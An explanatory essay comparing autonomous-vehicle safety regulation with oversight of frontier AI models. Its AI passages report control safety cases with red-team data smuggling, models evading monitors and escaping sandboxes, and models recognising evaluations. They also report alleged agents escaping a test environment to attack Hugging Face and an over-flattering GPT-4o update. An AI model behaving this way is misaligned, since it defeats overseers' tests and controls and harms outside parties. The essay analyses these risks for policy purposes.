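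This bill has had less support. A House subcommittee sent it to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. NHTSA is meanwhile preparing new voluntary guidance, which may have a chapter on safety cases. The agency will take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

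The United Nations is further along. On June 24, 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted rules requiring an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release. The rules come in two versions. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, countries can write the first, a global technical regulation, into their own law and apply it through either self-certification or type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before sale. The second, Regulation No. 185, relies on type approval. Under a UN notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, so it cannot take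 effect before late January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 gives assessors much more to check than the American bills do. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by the testing-tool vendor Foretellix, quotes the relevant paragraphs. A manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and what targets it set for covering the operational design domain and its edges. Assessors then judge whether the results from simulation, test tracks and public roads together support the claims. They can reject a safety case whose tests miss too many foreseeable conditions. But in October 2026 the UK listed requirements in the regulation that have no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

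### How far driving records can prove safety

Counting deaths as a fleet drives would be simpler than making a safety case, but it would take hundreds of millions of miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3.0, which gives 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Driving this far without a death would show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to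 about 578 million.

Waymo has now driven about that far. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's published method builds the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas it serves, then raises it to account for unreported injury crashes. The result therefore depends partly on the size of that adjustment, and Waymo did the analysis itself. Still, injury crashes are common enough that a difference this large over so many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

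This does not show that Waymo's cars cause 82% fewer deaths, because at the national rate 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few to measure a reduction of that size. The zero-death calculation also fails if any death has occurred. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the national figure counts deaths regardless of fault. The national figure also includes deaths on rural highways, where robotaxis rarely drive. Waymo accumulated its miles with many versions of its software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest version. A good average can also hide specific faults, such as those that led to Waymo's recalls.

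Near misses provide more data. A European Commission presentation, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of possible indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A company can track such a measure from the first week, but it would still have to show that the measure predicts crashes for its own vehicles.

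### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers write similar arguments, which companies could use in their release decisions and governments could use in regulation. They cautioned that much work remained before safety cases could inform those decisions well. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had set out the main kinds of argument earlier that year in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. Later, a developer could also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust.

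Most of the work in 2025 filled in these outlines for hypothetical systems. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, considers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team, a group playing the attacker, builds models that try to do this, and the developer measures how often the controls catch them. The argument also needs three claims: the red team brought out its models' full ability to smuggle data, the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and the developer estimated the remaining risk cautiously.

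Developers have also applied such arguments to real models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind described five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation, and argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). No model they tested showed worrying levels of either ability. But such an argument stops holding as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

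Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came closer to a full safety case. It combined evidence about the goals, abilities and monitoring of the company's models to argue that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

Safety engineers have objected that an argument about the model alone is too narrow. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, calls for safety cases that cover the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model. This view fits experience with Level 2 features, whose safety depends on the driver. But the approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know most of the systems that customers will build with it.

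### A robotaxi and an AI model compared

The two simplified arguments below have the same structure. The AI example concerns the first of Anthropic's thresholds, help with making known biological weapons.

| Part of the argument | Driverless taxi | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mapped streets in one city, no snow | One version, available only through the developer's service with safeguards on |
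| Top claim | It injures people no more often than a competent human driver would | It does not significantly help someone with basic training make a biological weapon |
| The company knows the dangers | Crash records and a list of hazards on those streets | Experts' accounts of where would-be attackers get stuck |
| The system handles them | Results from simulation, tracks and roads | Trials of novices with and without the model, and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
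| Failures stay contained | The car stops safely when a part fails | The developer detects dangerous use and closes the account |
| The company would notice a mistake | Crashes and near misses per mile | Reports of misuse and rewards for outsiders who break the safeguards |

The top claim for the taxi can be judged against human drivers on the same roads. The model has no agreed baseline. A developer could compare a novice who uses the model with one who has only a search engine, or with one who uses a rival's model. The second comparison makes the added risk look smaller. If every developer used it, each new model could pass while the total risk kept rising.

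The evidence that the system handles the dangers is also harder to interpret for a model than for a taxi. A taxi meets hazards more or less at random, so safe behavior in 99% of realistic scenarios is informative, but a person who wants a weapon looks for the scenarios where the model's safeguards fail. If safeguards block 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can reduce this chance by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, so the claim about containing failures matters much more for the model than for the taxi. That claim fails completely if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

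A developer may also not find out that it was wrong. A crash leaves damaged cars and usually a police report, while someone who uses a model's help to build a weapon will try to hide it. A developer cannot wait for a record of severe harms to accumulate, either. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000 per year. Running many copies of a model would not shorten that time much if the copies share the same flaw.

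Tests have a further weakness if a model can recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This could greatly weaken the evidence from such tests, although it does not prove that the model behaved differently. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving. Normally a developer could conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar tasks. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other 400 tests would count. The limit would then rise 25-fold to 3 in 400, or 7,500 in a million tasks.

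Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected tests, but engineers had programmed them to do so to cheat on emissions. An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Reading the model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but the institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Control arguments like Korbak's partly avoid the problem because the red team's models are trying to cause harm during the test, but these arguments still depend on those models showing their full ability.

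The contrast with cars is shrinking in one respect, because some newer driving systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such systems decide, to reproduce their behavior, or to find the cause of an accident. People who write safety cases for cars will have to deal with some of the same gaps, though they can still check their conclusions against crash statistics.

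### Who has to be convinced

Supporters of safety cases can reply that these gaps exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A list of good test scores leaves unstated the assumption that the model behaves the same way after release. In a safety case, the developer has to state that assumption as a claim and support it, so a reviewer can see that the support is weak. Anthropic had set out the steps of its reasoning on sabotage, so METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasoning.

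But the developer writes the safety case and also wants it to be accepted. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead. In 2006 a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards marked as open, but its customer accepted the work as finished.

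The Nimrod's safety case revealed some gaps, but nobody with the power to reject it acted on them. Regulation No. 185 lets an approval authority reject a safety case before the car goes on sale, while under the SELF DRIVE Act a regulator might never ask to see one. For AI, the closest legal counterpart is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025). Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, but they do not need the office's approval before release. Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies and can criticize such arguments in detail, though the developer still decides whether to release the model.

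## Self-certification, recalls and crash reports

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without outside approval. The government checks compliance afterward. AI developers also decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, so AI policymakers can learn from how self-certification has worked for driverless cars.

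### How the American system works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for brakes, lights, mirrors, airbags and other equipment. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards, a practice called *self-certification*. A company may not certify a vehicle if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading, according to the statute quoted in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

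NHTSA can investigate a vehicle once it is on the road. If the agency finds that the vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect, it can order a recall, in which the manufacturer notifies owners and fixes the problem for free. Manufacturers usually start a recall before NHTSA orders one. A robotaxi company can often fix a software fault by sending an update to its whole fleet. Waymo did this in June 2024 because its cars had trouble detecting poles in or near the road, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024).

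The standards mostly assume a human driver. The brake standard calls for a foot control, so a vehicle with no brake pedal may violate it however well its software drives. Because the standards hardly address how software drives, an SUV with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all of them even if its software runs red lights. NHTSA therefore has to treat bad driving by software as a defect and argue case by case that it creates an unreasonable risk. In September 2026, for example, someone petitioned the agency about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones and attached three links to videos. NHTSA opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the petition.

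A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption. It usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and federal law caps an exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has also ordered companies to report crashes, under rules that depend on the SAE level. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report the crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. If the only consequence is a towed vehicle, they must report it for an automated driving system (Level 3 and above) but not for a Level 2 feature. For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause at least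 $1,000 in damage.

A Level 2 label therefore reduces what federal regulators learn, as it does in California. The missing reports could matter, because 25 of the 31 crashes that NHTSA was investigating in 2021 involved Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature (Fodouop 2023, *The Road to Optimal Safety*). Brookings pointed out that companies also did not have to report how many miles they drove, so the reports alone were not enough to calculate a crash rate. Fodouop objected that companies described crashes in a text box on a PDF form, although a car's sensors record a terabyte of data in less than an hour. He proposed that NHTSA reconstruct each crash in simulation and use what it learned to update its standards, but said the agency had not begun building the capacity to do this.

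### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

European countries use type approval, in which an authority decides whether a design can go on sale, usually after an approved laboratory has tested it. In 2022 the EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles that also require the authority to audit how the company manages safety. The EU initially limited these approvals to small production runs.

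Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government decide which vehicles count as self-driving. It can authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the Act's aim is for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information is a crime, and senior managers can also be liable. The Act also restricts marketing that suggests an unauthorised car can drive itself, so a company could not advertise full self-driving while telling regulators that its product was only driver assistance. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027, so it has no record yet to compare with the American one.

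Approval before sale can also fail. American and European authorities had approved the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars before researchers measured the exhaust on real roads and exposed the cheating. A regulator that approves designs in advance still needs to check them afterward.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a normal fallback for a Level 4 car, but here it made her injuries worse.

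Cruise met officials from the California DMV the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said that the footage ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to show the full video but had connection problems, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

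The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It called the cars "not safe for the public's operation" and said the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and, separately, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The reporting order gave the authorities grounds to punish Cruise for what it left out. But they discovered the omission through another source, which they might not have had if the crash had drawn less attention.

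### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's certificate

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It certified the vehicle itself in 2022, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for the certification. Zoox later applied for an exemption to run a commercial service. NHTSA granted it for two years in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

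Tesla certified its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and began commercial service with it in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own determination that some standards do not apply to them. In *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, says the Zoox case had made clear that the agency expected companies to seek exemptions. She calls Tesla's decision to certify instead "gobsmacking".

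A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a driverless car. NHTSA's own rulemaking weakens that argument. In June, the agency had proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, and it would have little reason to remove a requirement that did not apply. It has begun eight such rulemakings in a year and says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

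Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found that the public version of Tesla's answer was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. NHTSA can read the answer, but the public cannot learn how a car without a brake pedal meets a standard that requires one.

How well the Cybercab drives is a separate question, and NHTSA has only started to write standards for driving behavior. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends and wants the tests to be objective, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether it complies.

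Morrison also wrote to the industry that month about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes him calling this a "functional insufficiency". A standard test could catch a car that ignores flares and flashing lights, but it would be less useful for situations the test's designers had not anticipated.

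### Waymo's recall and the freeway ban

A recall can also fail to fix the problem. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled thousands of vehicles, and its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company resumed freeway service later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed work zone, on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

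On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets. By November 30 it had issued two more recalls, one still without a fix, as Carscoops reported that month.

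Under the federal recall, Waymo had chosen the fix and gone back to the freeways before the problem was solved. The state permit gave the DMV more control, because Waymo has to convince the department that its corrections work before it can return. The DMV could also limit the ban to the roads where the cars had failed, so Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. In 2023, the department had stopped Cruise's whole driverless service.

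### The dispute over the lesson for AI

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, argued for stricter oversight in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She wrote that AI companies, like carmakers, "should not be left to police themselves". She opposed a ban or a pause, but wanted agencies to define where an AI system may operate and issue permits accordingly. She thought agencies had too few people who understood the technology. To recruit more of them, she proposed better pay, government placements in university labs and scholarships.

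Her evidence included a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had discarded correct laser measurements. Such crashes made her doubt that replacing drivers with software would make roads safer. Data since then are strong evidence against that doubt, at least for Waymo, whose cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

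Her argument about self-policing has held up better, since Cruise's incomplete reports and Waymo's failed fix both came after her article. The good results also come from one company. Brookings described a tentative comparison in San Francisco that put Waymo's crash rate slightly below that of Uber's human drivers and considerably below Cruise's. Both robotaxi companies had permission to operate, and the federal standards provided no way to tell which was safer.

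Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer (2026) draw the opposite lesson in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have created a national framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Both failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer argue that deploying driverless cars earlier would have saved many of them, though they accept that the bills would not have prevented every death. They see the same mistake in more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country, and they want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

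The number of deaths that driverless cars could have prevented depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose they had covered 1% of all miles in those years with an 80% lower risk of death. They would have prevented about 2,200 deaths (278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). Both assumptions are generous. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 1% over seven years is about 224 billion miles, more than 800 times the distance covered by Waymo's analysis through June 2026. Nobody has yet shown an 80% reduction in deaths. Even so, 2,200 deaths would be a serious harm from delay, and an earlier start might have led to a much larger fleet today.

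It is less clear that the bills would have brought that start forward. They would have raised the cap on exemptions, but Waymo's cars had steering wheels and pedals and did not need an exemption. Arizona welcomed driverless cars throughout this period, yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix only in October 2020. In 2018 an Uber test car near Phoenix killed a woman pushing a bicycle, after its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. According to Brookings, most carmakers then gave up on selling self-driving cars to the public and turned to ride services. Immature technology probably held the industry back more than the lack of a federal law.

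Frazier and Thierer's argument is stronger when applied to the present. Mark Fagan, who studies driverless-car regulation at Harvard Kennedy School, said at an event covered by Harvard Law School that the biggest obstacle was now opposition from competing industries. Taxi and rideshare drivers in Massachusetts were collecting signatures for a ballot measure that would require a safety driver in every autonomous vehicle. If Waymo's injury figures hold in Boston, that requirement would cause avoidable injuries.

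The argument is harder to apply to AI. A driverless car replaces a human driver whose crash rate is known, so researchers can estimate the harm from delay, but most uses of a general-purpose model have no such baseline. The 2017 bills would have left NHTSA's recall power in place, but Congress has given no agency a comparable power over AI models, so blocking state laws would remove most of the binding American rules on frontier development. Frazier and Thierer want "real-world results" to guide policy, but many of the results for cars exist because regulators required companies to report crashes. Waymo's own safety comparison, for example, uses the crashes it reports under the federal order.

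At the same Harvard event, Andrew Miller, a writer on transportation, argued for relying on liability. Companies would certify their own safety and pay for any incident on the road. As evidence that unsafe firms face consequences, he cited Cruise, which he said a single crash had destroyed. But regulators stopped Cruise's service, partly because of what it had failed to tell them, so its collapse is weak evidence that liability alone would be enough. Fagan thought regulators should reflect what their constituents want. He saw nothing wrong with Arizona accepting fewer rules and relying on liability while California put safety first.

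Liability works best when victims know who harmed them and the company can afford to pay, as is usually the case when a robotaxi hits someone. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage when those responsible might escape a lawsuit or could not cover the damage. The worst harms from frontier AI fit that description, since a court may never learn which model helped an attacker, and a pandemic could cost more than any developer owns. Even for cars, Fodouop found that the few lawsuits over automated driving had been settled, dismissed or were still pending, so they gave companies little guidance about how safe a system must be.

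### Disclosure and inspection for AI

An AI developer that approves its own model is self-certifying, but it has no equivalent of NHTSA's standards and usually checks the model against a policy it wrote itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like the federal car rules, SB 53 does not require approval before release.

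SB 53 and the EU's voluntary code of practice also include versions of the crash-reporting order:

| Rule | Examples of what companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order (2025 version) | A death, a hospital trip or an airbag going off | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
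| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |

These duties are useful only if the developer notices the incident. A robotaxi company would rarely need an outsider to tell it about a crash, but an AI developer might. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

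The attack also exposes a gap in SB 53's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that harms only computers might not qualify. It could still fall under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. California sued OpenAI in November under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If these allegations are true, the state faced the same problem as the officials who relied on Cruise's account of its crash.

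Outside assessors could reduce that dependence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently within agreed scopes, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

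This is more openness than Tesla offered the public about the Cybercab, and it brings in some of the expertise that Cummings found lacking in government. But unlike bank examiners, these assessors don't work for a regulator that can impose penalties. The companies chose to admit them, and a less careful developer could refuse.

### Recalling a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it more easily than a carmaker can recall a car. It can change the safeguards, restore an earlier version or shut the model down for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

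No recall of this kind is possible once the model's weights are public. Anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, hosting sites can delete the files, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These steps would make the model harder to find and use, but they would not disable a copy on someone's own computer, and neither would an order from the Commission.

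Defects in open models therefore have to be found and fixed mostly before release, which favors something closer to type approval for open models with dangerous capabilities. An assessor would have to test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, because some users will try to remove them too. The developer could also offer the model only through its own servers for several months, while it can still withdraw the model, and then publish the weights if no serious problem appears. This delay would hold back researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and the developer might still miss people who hide their misuse or wait for the weights.
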